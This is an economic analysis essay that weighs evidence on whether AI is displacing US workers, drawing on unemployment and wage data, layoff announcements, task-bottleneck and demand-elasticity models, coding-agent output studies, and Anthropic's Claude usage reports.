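Another approach is to compare companies that adopt AI with similar companies that don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't do this because ADP removes the firms' identities. Instead, they grouped states by how much people there use Claude. They found that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest use and fell least in those with the lowest. But states that use Claude heavily also tend to have large technology industries, so the comparison may partly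 reflect a slump in technology hiring.

Denmark has detailed records that the American researchers lack. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that employment of early-career workers had fallen there too, but not because of AI, since workplaces that adopted it created and eliminated jobs at the same rate as others. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite this to support their case. The Danish study shows that employment of young workers in exposed jobs can fall for other reasons, though Denmark is a small economy and the study appeared in 2025, before the newest AI agents. Even firm-level data would leave some doubt, because companies choose whether to adopt AI. An expanding firm may buy AI and hire people because it is growing, and a firm that expects to need fewer juniors may stop hiring them before it adopts AI.

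## What the unemployment rate can miss

Slow hiring harms young people but barely moves the unemployment rate. AI could also push people out of the labor force, into worse occupations or onto lower pay, and McCrory's comparison of exposed and unexposed jobs would not detect any of this.

### People who leave the labor force

The unemployment rate may have missed job losses in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000, yet the rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the lower rate to people leaving the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year.

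Before rounding, the unemployment rate fell by 0.11 percentage points to 4.03 percent, according to economist Guy Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026). In a labor force of about 172 million, that is roughly 190,000 fewer unemployed people, close to the 178,000 by which the labor force shrank. The number of people with jobs therefore hardly changed in the household survey. But these net totals would look the same if 178,000 unemployed people had stopped looking for work, which would be bad news for job seekers, or if 178,000 older workers had retired and unemployed people had taken their places, which would be good news.

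Berger also warns against reading much into one month's figures. After revisions, employers added 3,000 jobs in September and 144,000 in October, and the average for the three months to November was 47,000.

The annual fall of 1 million is mostly a statistical artifact. Each January the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) updates the population estimates it uses to scale the CPS up to the whole country. According to BLS's *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026), the latest update cut the counted labor force by 1.4 million, largely because the new estimates contain fewer men aged 25 to 54 and more women aged 65 and over. BLS did not revise its 2025 figures, so comparing November 2025 with November 2026 mixes two sets of population estimates. Berger uses an experimental BLS series that corrects for this and finds that the labor force grew by 337,000 over the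 year. It had grown by more than 1 million the year before.

The update did not affect the unemployment rate, but it lowered the participation rate by 0.4 percentage points. Participation was 62.5 percent in November 2025, according to NAM's *Labor Participation Edges Higher as Employment Ratios Slip*, and 61.8 percent a year later, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Excluding the update's effect, participation fell by about 0.3 points, or 800,000 people.

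If AI had displaced all 800,000 of those people and they all still wanted work, counting them as unemployed would raise the November rate from 4.0 to about 4.5 percent. That would be a serious loss, but far below Amodei's 10 percent. The assumption is also extreme, because the population is aging. *U.S.-born labor force will shrink over the next decade*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, forecasts that the US-born population aged 20 to 64 will shrink every year for a decade. The share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs, which retirement barely affects, held steady at 80.7 percent in November.

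Eckhardt and Goldschlag's study found no increase in exits from the labor force among workers exposed to AI. It is still the best evidence on this question, but its data end in early 2025, before the newest AI agents.

### Fewer workers, fewer jobs needed

Immigration has changed how many jobs the economy must add to keep unemployment steady. Edelberg, Veuger and Watson (2026), in *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026*, estimate that between 10,000 and 295,000 more people left the United States than arrived in 2025. Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou, in *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, call the number of new jobs needed each month to hold the unemployment rate constant the break-even rate. A rough version is

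break-even jobs per month = yearly labor force growth × (1 − unemployment rate) ÷ 12.

To keep unemployment at 4 percent, employers need to add about 27,000 jobs a month if the labor force grows by 337,000 a year, and 80,000 a month if it grows by 1 million. They added an average of 58,000 a month in the six months to November. Unemployment would have risen despite those gains at the earlier, faster rate of labor force growth, but in 2026 they were enough to bring it down.

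Morgan Stanley puts the break-even rate at about 50,000 jobs a month, while two Federal Reserve economists think it could be close to zero, according to *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the rate is that low, a month of small job losses no longer reliably signals a downturn, as Axios notes in *Rock-bottom immigration rates leave mark on U.S. economy* (2026).

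David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculates that two years of 2.3 percent economic growth should have produced about 155,000 jobs a month. The economy added 48,000 a month in the year to September. Kelly mainly blames a shortage of workers caused by immigration policy. AI could also cause such a gap by letting companies grow without hiring, but then people who wanted work should have had more trouble finding it, and unemployment should have risen. It fell from 4.6 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent a year later, which fits a shortage of workers better.

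The shortage of new workers could still be hiding some job losses from AI. When few people enter the labor force, employers have more reason to hire those whom AI has displaced elsewhere. The same amount of displacement might have raised unemployment noticeably in a year when the labor force grew by a million.

The median unemployed person had been searching for work for 12.2 weeks in November, a five-year high, and 28 percent of the unemployed had been looking for at least 27 weeks. Berger calls the median a false signal because the number of people out of work for 15 weeks or more has not changed over the year, while the number with shorter spells has fallen. That raises the median without anyone being worse off. This is a fair reading of the whole market, but the group having the most trouble finding work did not shrink during a year of falling unemployment. If AI is making it harder to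 find a new job in exposed occupations, as Kaymak's results suggest it might be, some of that group may have come from those occupations.

### McCrory's forecast so far

McCrory predicted in July that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year. The latest rate at the time was 4.2 percent, for June, and the forecast has held for its first few months. Berger expects further gradual declines in early 2027, although tighter monetary policy may slow or reverse them later. The figures for July 2027 are due on 6 August.

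The falling unemployment rate is weak support for McCrory's reasoning. Slow labor force growth has helped keep the rate down, and AI could easily be adding one or two tenths of a point to a rate that is falling for other reasons.

### Lower pay

Average hourly wages rose by 3.0 percent over the year to November while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so real wages fell. Inflation affects all workers, so this fall alone is not evidence that AI has lowered pay. A better test is whether wages have grown more slowly in jobs that are more exposed to AI than in other jobs.

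Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, report that AI has slowed wage growth in highly exposed jobs. They matched Anthropic's exposure scores to official wage data for 321 occupations and counted a job as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5. Only 11 occupations did, employing 5.8 million workers in total. Using difference-in-differences to compare 2015 to 2022 with 2023 to 2025, they found that real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in the exposed jobs and detected no effect on employment. They conclude that companies are taking the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff, which costs workers $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 for each exposed worker.

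The finding would be awkward for McCrory, because a technology that makes workers more productive should tend to raise their pay. But the 6.7 percent doesn't hold up well. Edlich and Slok's regression measures the level of wages, so the result is a single shortfall across the whole period, not slower growth every year. It also depends heavily on the cutoff:

| Exposure score that counts as high | Estimated effect on real wages |
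|---|---|
| At least 0.4 | −1.9 percent |
| At least 0.5 | −6.7 percent |
| At least 0.6 | −1.7 percent, not statistically significant |

The main result does not lie between the other two, although Edlich and Slok write that it does. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 removes four occupations from the exposed group: database architects, financial analysts, software testers and statistical assistants. For those four to account for the difference, their relative pay would have had to fall by roughly 15 percent. According to the study's appendix, their real wages fell by 0.2 to 5.4 percent from 2022 to 2024.

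A more likely explanation is that the main estimate uses the exposure score itself instead of a yes-or-no cutoff. Edlich and Slok describe a cutoff, but they also report an estimate for blue-collar jobs, none of which scores above 0.12. They could not have calculated that estimate with a cutoff, because every blue-collar job would fall below it. If they used the score, 6.7 percent is the predicted gap between a job with no exposure and a job with a score of 1, but no job scores that high. The 11 exposed occupations average about 0.63 and the others about 0.15, so the predicted gap between the two groups would be roughly 3 percent.

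The most dramatic figure in the study, a 24.3 percent decline for service workers, has the same problem because medical transcriptionists are the only service occupation above the cutoff. The estimate either describes transcriptionists alone or extends a pattern among barely exposed jobs, such as concierges and police officers, to a hypothetical service job that is fully exposed. Edlich and Slok do advise caution about this estimate.

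Much of the measured loss may also have happened before 2023, when employers in restaurants and warehouses were raising pay quickly to attract scarce workers. Between 2022 and 2024, real wages fell by an average of 0.9 percent across the 11 exposed occupations and rose by 0.4 percent across the rest, a gap of 1.3 points, far smaller than 6.7. Edlich and Slok accept that the aftermath of the pandemic may have affected their results. The simple average also gives statistical assistants as much weight as customer service representatives, who make up nearly half of the exposed workers and whose real pay rose by 2.6 percent.

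The study also can't support the claim that companies are cutting pay *instead of* jobs. Its estimate for employment is −6.4 percent, almost as large as the one for wages, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −23 to +11 percent. The data are therefore consistent with either a substantial loss of jobs or no loss.

Edlich and Slok work for Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, and their report carries the usual warning that Apollo may hold investments inconsistent with its analysis. It is hard to say which result would benefit Apollo. Other economists can repeat the analysis because the wage data and exposure scores are public. The flaws in the study's design are a better reason to doubt its findings than its connection to Apollo. A relative wage loss of 1 to 3 percent is plausible, though ADP payroll records showed that young workers' base salaries followed similar paths in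 more and less exposed jobs.

### Moving to another occupation

A displaced paralegal who becomes a receptionist before the next monthly survey is never counted as unemployed. If many workers were doing this, the mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast.

The Yale Budget Lab tracks that mix with CPS data, using a measure known as a dissimilarity index:

index = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of the change in each one's share of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs.

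If programmers fell from 3 to 2 percent of workers, nurses rose from 4 to 5 percent, and nothing else changed, the index would be ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 percent, meaning that 1 percent of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. The lab measures the change since ChatGPT's release and compares it with the change over a similar period when computers and the internet were spreading.

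In the October 2025 edition, Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had changed only about 1 percentage point more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread. The change had also begun to speed up before ChatGPT's release, so AI is unlikely to have caused all of it. A year later, the lab still saw no clear link between AI use and employment. McCrory likewise remarked that workers were not switching occupations any faster than before.

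The index would detect a large shift of workers between occupations, but it can miss smaller ones. About 165 million Americans have jobs. If AI had pushed 500,000 of them into different occupations, the index would rise by at most 0.3 percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes such as the growth of nursing or the decline of retail. The index also doesn't change when a programmer leaves a good job for a worse programming job.

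### Customer service and other single occupations

Losses that are too small to see in national totals can be large for one occupation. Edlich and Slok's appendix gives changes between 2022 and 2024 for every job they studied:

| Occupation | Exposure score | Employment | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | −17.2% | −6.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.70 | −5.3% | +2.6% |
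| Data entry keyers | 0.67 | −14.0% | +3.2% |
| Market research analysts | 0.65 | +7.8% | +2.1% |
| Financial analysts | 0.57 | +16.9% | −0.2% |
| Software developers | 0.29 | +7.8% | +1.3% |
| Telemarketers | 0.29 | −31.2% | +0.8% |

Employment fell in 6 of the 11 highly exposed occupations and rose in the other 5, so high exposure did not always mean fewer jobs. Some of the declines began long before language models. Software and offshoring, for example, had been reducing data entry jobs for years. Employment fell for programmers but rose for software developers, which may partly be because employers changed the job title.

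Customer service is the most important case because it is by far the largest of the highly exposed occupations. Its 5.3 percent fall in employment is roughly 150,000 jobs. Even if all of those workers had become and stayed unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. Average wages in customer service and data entry rose while jobs disappeared, but pay is a poor guide to what happened to the workers, because the average would also rise if employers cut the newest and lowest-paid staff first.

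Customer support representatives who left for lower-paid work in other fields would have lost income without adding to unemployment. If many did so, that would help explain why McCrory saw no rise in unemployment in that occupation.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures, gives these totals:

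| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| Since 2023 | 214,218 | Not given |

The total for 2026 is 160 percent higher than for the same months of 2025, but it is still small compared with the labor market's normal turnover. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, or nearly 19 million in eleven months, so the cuts attributed to AI come to less than 1 percent. If all 142,393 people had lost their jobs and none had found another, the unemployment rate would have been 0.08 percentage points higher. However, Challenger mostly counts large, public announcements, so it misses a small firm that quietly lets two bookkeepers go.

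Announced cuts are also plans, and some take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). The number of cuts attributed to AI was more than 16 times October's, and this one long-term plan probably explains much of the jump, since a trend in the technology would be unlikely to change so abruptly.

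More industries are now citing AI as a reason for job cuts. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, pointed to consumer products makers and insurers as well as technology companies. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, more than in any other month on record, including during the 2008 financial crisis.

Yet employers announced 692,510 job cuts through November, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier. If AI were adding to the usual layoffs, that total should be rising. Much of the fall reflects the mass cuts of government jobs in 2025, but cuts outside government also fell by nearly a quarter. Hiring plans rose by 36 percent. Technology is an exception, with 16 percent more cuts than in 2025. Outside technology, the figures are consistent with the suspicion that some employers now attribute cuts to AI that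 they would once have explained differently.

Companies have a motive to attribute layoffs to AI, because doing so makes them sound more efficient than admitting to weak sales or to hiring too many people. In the Washington Examiner's *88,000 layoffs later, here’s why I’m still not panicking about AI*, an investor says that nearly every business plan he has reviewed in the past two years mentions AI, mostly to justify a higher valuation. He is describing pitches to investors, so this is better evidence of the temptation to cite AI than of what caused the layoffs. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast think an employer that cites AI should name the work that AI changes. This is a sensible standard because it at least makes the employer's claim possible to check.

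Other companies have reasons not to mention AI. Blaming it for layoffs can anger staff and customers, and a firm that stops replacing people who leave doesn't have to give a reason. The Challenger total could therefore include layoffs that AI didn't cause and still leave out most of the jobs that AI has eliminated.

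## Why automating tasks need not remove jobs

McCrory observes that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any O*NET occupation. This can explain why employment has held up only if the remaining tasks limit what automation can achieve and customers want enough of the product to keep people busy with those tasks.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose AI speeds up a share *s* of a worker's job by a factor of *k*, and the rest takes as long as before. Work that used to take one day now takes (1 − s) + s/k days, so output per worker rises by a factor of

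1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k).

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

Automating 90 percent of a job therefore yields at most a tenfold gain, the figure Amodei used in May. If AI already does half of a job ten times as fast, making that half instant speeds up the whole job only from 1.8 to 2 times the original pace. This is one way AI can improve very quickly while national productivity barely changes.

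The same limit applies to a whole economy. Infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2 percent, according to Princeton's notes (2026) on work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti.

But a bottleneck that limits productivity can preserve an occupation without protecting most of its jobs. If workers become ten times as productive and customers buy no more than before, an employer needs one worker where it used to need ten. McCrory's explanation therefore has to include more than the bottleneck.

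### When the remaining tasks matter more

In an O-ring model, a job's output depends on the quality of each of its tasks, multiplied together. Michael Kremer introduced the idea in 1993 and named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies it to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

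Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model step by step. Quality rises in proportion to the time a worker spends on a task. Take a job with four tasks, each done at a quality of 1, so that output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. AI takes over two of them at a quality of only 0.8. The worker now has twice as long for each of the other two and does them at a quality of 2, so output is

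0.8 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 2.56.

Output would rise in this example as long as the AI did its tasks more than half as well as the worker had. The worker also becomes more valuable to the employer, which would typically raise their wage.

The assumption about time and quality is optimistic, since a lawyer who spends twice as long on a client's strategy rarely produces one twice as good. If the extra hours added nothing, output in the example would fall to 0.64, because the AI does its share slightly worse. The benefit depends on whether the worker was short of time for the remaining tasks, which is plausible for doctors and managers but less so for someone answering routine emails.

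Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way. This applies to Anthropic's observed exposure too, because a high score could mean that AI has freed a worker to concentrate on the hardest part of the job.

Their model also implies that automation can happen in jumps even if AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating others. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar result by looking at the order of tasks. AI saves the most when it can do several consecutive steps without handing the work back to a person. Much of the gain therefore comes only once AI is good enough at all of those steps.

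Employers also gain the most from automating the last task in a job. Imas imagines a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm still has to pay the worker if 19 other tasks need a person, but it saves the whole wage if that task is the only one left. A reader of the article pointed out that this implies workers could become more and more valuable until they suddenly lost their jobs. If so, steady employment in 2026 is weak evidence about what happens once AI can do the remaining tasks.

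For the same reason, Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants. Consultants do many tasks that depend on one another, whereas long-haul drivers mostly drive. Language models have little to do with driving, so a measure based on Claude use would largely miss this risk.

Firms can also redesign jobs, as McCrory's argument assumes. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI starts reading scans. The hospital could have its radiologists both advise other doctors and oversee the AI, or it could split these duties between two specialists. In the second case, some of the work moves to a different occupation, and a study that treats occupations as fixed would mismeasure what happened to the workers.

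### Which skills the remaining tasks require

Automation's effect on pay depends on whether it removes the easy or the difficult parts of a job. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) argues that removing the easy parts raises the skill the job requires. Fewer people can then do it, so wages rise while employment falls. Removing the difficult parts opens the job to more people, which lowers wages but allows employment to grow.

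Bookkeepers and accounting clerks are an example of the first case. Computers took over many of their tasks between 1980 and 2018. Employment fell by a third, but real hourly wages rose by nearly 40 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*.

This example supports only part of McCrory's account. Automation made the remaining bookkeepers more valuable, but a third of the jobs disappeared. Over 38 years, that is a loss of about 1 percent a year, which employers can manage by not replacing everyone who retires or leaves. The same loss over five years would be about 8 percent a year and would probably require layoffs. Amodei's argument about speed matters because even a familiar kind of automation could cause unemployment if it happened fast enough.

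Autor and Thompson's theory also leaves open whether AI will remain "skill-biased", as McCrory describes it. If AI handled difficult diagnoses and left people to reassure patients, medical training would become less valuable.

### Whether customers want more

The effect on the number of jobs depends heavily on how strongly customers respond to prices, which economists measure with the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 1.5, a 1 percent fall in price leads people to buy roughly 1.5 percent more.

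Suppose productivity rises by a factor of *g* and the price falls to match, to 1/g of its old level. With a constant elasticity, customers buy g^e times as much. Each worker makes g times as much, so the number of workers needed changes by a factor of

g^e ÷ g = g^(e − 1).

| Elasticity (e) | Sales if productivity doubles | Employment if productivity doubles | Employment if productivity rises tenfold |
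|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | −29% | −68% |
| 1 | 2 times | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | +41% | +216% |

Higher productivity creates jobs in the occupation when the elasticity is above 1 and removes them when it is below 1. Larger productivity gains magnify either effect, so a tenfold gain could be very good or very bad for the same workers.

The Jevons argument that cheaper work can mean more jobs assumes that the price elasticity of demand is above 1. In *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, Angelo (2026) reports that Torsten Slok of Apollo applies the argument to professional work and expects AI to create more lawyers and accountants.

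He may be right about lawyers, since many people with legal problems can't afford one. Demand for accounting is less likely to grow, because a company that has to file one set of accounts a year won't file two just because the price has halved. Demand can also become less elastic over time as customers get all they want. Farming became much more productive, but people could eat only so much more, and its share of employment has fallen toward zero in rich countries.

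The table also assumes that the whole saving reaches customers. If wages are only half of a firm's costs, doubling productivity lowers total costs by a quarter instead of a half. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 1.54 times as much, but each worker produces twice as much, so employment falls by 23 percent instead of rising by 41 percent. The elasticity would have to exceed about 2.4 to prevent job losses. The result is the same if wages are the only cost but the firm keeps half of the saving as profit. Office work often has few costs besides wages, so the Jevons argument is stronger there, but AI costs money and firms do not always cut their prices.

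Apart from the problem of speed, the Jevons argument fails if AI can meet the additional demand without human help. Jevons's steam engines used less coal per unit of work but still needed coal to run.

However, job losses in one occupation need not raise national unemployment. Customers who save money on accounting can spend it on something else, which supports other jobs.

### Weak links in the whole economy

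Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), describe where such spending might go. They treat the economy as a collection of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the least productive tasks, the "weak links" in McCrory's essay, limit total output.

A household might spend $50 on manufactured goods and $50 on care for an elderly parent. If automation cuts the price of the goods by 90 percent and the household keeps buying the same amounts of both, its spending on goods falls to $5, and care rises from 50 to 91 percent of its spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. When productivity grows faster in some sectors than in others, the slower sectors take up a growing share of the economy.

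Automation therefore has two opposing effects on workers' share of national income. It lowers the share because machines do more of the work, but it also makes the machines' output cheaper, which raises the share that goes to the tasks people still do. In one of the economists' examples, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. People eventually do almost none of the tasks, yet they still earn about two-thirds of national income. The economists say they don't know enough about how automation progresses to tell which effect will be larger.

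This result supports McCrory's claim about income better than his claim about unemployment. In the model, the amount of labor is fixed and all of it is employed, so unemployment can't occur. In reality, an accountant may not want to become a carer, or may need years of training to do so. Weak links show where jobs could exist after automation, but displaced workers may not reach those jobs quickly, and the jobs may not suit them.

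### What coding agents did to software output

McCrory's most concrete evidence of weak links comes from software. According to 新智元, he cites data showing that coding agents increased the amount of code 10 to 20 times, while software releases rose by only 30 percent and app use did not rise.

The figures match those in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study includes three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which write code under a developer's supervision; and autonomous agents, which work alone on a task and submit the result.

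Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They used the previous year because many apparent non-adopters in the same year could have been using AI privately. They then measured how weekly output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Stage of production | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
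| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Developers chose their own tools and may have adopted them just as a busy period began. To check for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other, Docker, raised them by 23 percent, far less than the 109 percent for interactive agents.

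Demirer and colleagues report 17 times as much code for all three kinds of tool together, but this figure should be treated with caution. It is the sum of separate estimates for different groups of developers, some from 2022 and some from 2025, and it includes autonomous agents, for which the researchers have no estimate of releases. Without those agents, the estimates are about 11 times as much code and 1.3 times as many releases. AI also tends to write wordy code, so lines are a poor measure of useful work and commits are a better one. Commits rose by about 145 percent with autocomplete and interactive agents combined, still far more than the 30 percent rise in releases.

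The estimate for releases is less certain than the others because it leaves out most developers, who had not released anything in the weeks before adoption. Releases rose by 29 percent among developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but hardly changed among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for that effort, so even an infinite supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent if people did all the later stages as before. Agents raised releases by more than that because they also help with the later stages. The researchers acknowledge that the model is highly simplified, but it fits the results for autocomplete well.

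Developers also released about 100,000 new apps on Apple's App Store in April 2026, up from 30,000–50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025. Yet the total use of each month's new apps during their first three months did not rise. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to discover and use them.

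More recent data also show rising activity, but not whether it produced useful software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that developers uploaded code to GitHub 80 percent more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with usual annual growth of 15 percent. Neither study covers software that companies build only for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

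The study supports the bottleneck argument well, but it does not measure employment. If each developer released 30 percent more, a firm that wanted only as many releases as before could make them with about 23 percent fewer developers. The flat use of apps also counts against the Jevons argument, which assumes that customers will want more software as it gets cheaper to make. Many apps were already free, so this is not a clean test of how people respond to prices. But the flat use suggests that demand for consumer apps, at least, will not grow enough to keep many more developers busy.

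### If AI learns the remaining tasks

All of this depends on some essential tasks resisting automation and people remaining better at them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, workers' share of income falls to zero if AI eventually does every task. The bottleneck in software is already moving. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, but autonomous agents also submit finished changes for review. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes on more of the later stages.

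Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, replies that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the largest gains. This argument is about timing, and people who expect faster progress in AI do not accept it. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because the blogger thinks automation will happen sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Evidence from past automation can't settle the disagreement, because no earlier technology could learn as wide a range of tasks as AI can.

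Some tasks might also stay with people even if AI could do them. 新智元's summary of McCrory's argument includes social constraints among the possible weak links. For example, a law that requires a human judge would protect that job however good AI became at judging. But such rules cover a small part of the economy, and governments can change them.

Workers might keep a substantial income even as their share of tasks approaches zero. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a theoretical paper, models when labor income would collapse. In the model, that income survives if the remaining human work gains value as fast as the amount of it shrinks. If people's share of tasks halved, each remaining task would have to earn twice as much. Even then, a few people could have very high pay while many had no work.

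Finally, *Five misunderstandings about AI’s labor impacts* lists comparative advantage among the things people overlook when they predict the end of human employment. Even if AI were better than people at everything, computing power would be limited, and its owners would use it where it earned the most. Suppose an AI system is 100 times as productive as a person at drug research but only twice as productive at bookkeeping. While computing power is scarce, it makes sense to use the system for research and leave bookkeeping to people.

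Comparative advantage can preserve jobs without preserving good wages. If AI could do an hour of a bookkeeper's work with $2 of computing power, few employers would pay a person more than $2 for it. Many people would leave the labor force rather than work for that wage.

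## What Claude usage shows about human expertise

If AI is "skill-biased", as McCrory argues, skilled people should get more out of it than others. Anthropic has studied this using records of Claude usage and surveys of Claude users. The results mostly support McCrory's view that skilled people benefit more, but they are much weaker evidence about how many skilled people employers will want.

### Prompts, answers and difficult tasks

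Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations in the Claude app and 1 million API records from a week in November 2025 for *Economic primitives*, its January 2026 Economic Index report. Claude then answered the same questions about each one, including how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's prompt and Claude's answer, how long a person would take to do the task alone, and whether Claude succeeded.

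In places where people write more sophisticated prompts, Claude also gives more sophisticated answers. The correlation is 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' skill determines how effective Claude is.

That goes too far, because years of schooling measure how hard a text is to read, not how much it helps. A model that simply matched its users' style would also produce the same correlation. National averages are poor evidence about two colleagues in the same office, though Anthropic partly answers this objection in its June report with a correlation of 0.87 across conversations. But it also found almost no difference in reading level between prompt and answer for emails, blogs and academic papers, possibly because people often paste in a draft, and an edited draft reads like the original.

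Claude succeeded less often on harder tasks. In the app, it succeeded at 70 percent of tasks that needed less than a high school education and 66 percent of college-level ones. In the API data, its success rate fell from about 60 percent for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45 percent for tasks of five hours or more, dropping below 50 percent at 3.5 hours. In the app, the rate fell so slowly with task length that Anthropic's trend line would reach 50 percent only at about 19 hours.

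Users may account for part of that gap, because someone using the app can notice a mistake and ask again, while each API record is a single request and answer. But businesses and app users also choose different tasks. Both probably avoid tasks they expect Claude to get wrong, so neither rate shows how Claude would do on a random sample of office work.

McCrory said in January that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks and that "human oversight, direction and iteration is thus that much more valuable", according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

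The same report also has some evidence against the view that AI favors skilled workers. The tasks people use Claude for require 14.4 years of schooling on average, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy. If AI took those tasks out of people's jobs, the remaining work would require less education on average, a net effect Anthropic calls deskilling. Travel agents, for example, would no longer plan itineraries but would still print tickets and collect payment. Some jobs would change in the opposite direction; property managers would lose bookkeeping but keep contract negotiations.

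Which of these is right depends on whether AI's work on complex tasks still needs an expert to check it. In November 2025 it did, since Claude failed in about a third of app conversations and half of API requests. When Anthropic allowed for those failures, its estimate of AI's contribution to productivity growth over the next decade fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 with app data and 1.0 with API data. But this reason for keeping experts weakens as the models become more reliable.

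### Practice with Claude

*Learning curves*, the Economic Index report of March 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), used conversations from 5 to 12 February to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to give it a whole task to finish alone. They were also 7 percentage points more likely to be using it for work.

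Their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The advantage was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 when it also accounted for country, AI model and type of use. Anthropic suggests that these users may have learned how to get what they want from Claude.

An advantage of that size could appear without any learning if less successful users quit. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half have work that suits Claude and succeed 80 percent of the time, while the other half succeed 60 percent of the time, so the average is 70 percent. If half of the second group quits within six months, the average among the remaining 75 people rises to about 73 percent. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and says that early adopters may also be more technical than later ones. To separate learning from quitting, it would have to follow the same people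 from their first week.

Even if the learning is real, users are getting better at using Claude, which is different from gaining expertise in a profession. An advantage that people can acquire in six months gives little protection to an accountant whose value lies in 20 years of experience. Longer-standing users' preference for collaboration may also depend on the product. Coding has been moving from the app to more automated tools, so a programmer who delegates heavily in Claude Code could still look like a collaborator in the app data.

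### Who plans, who codes and who recovers from errors

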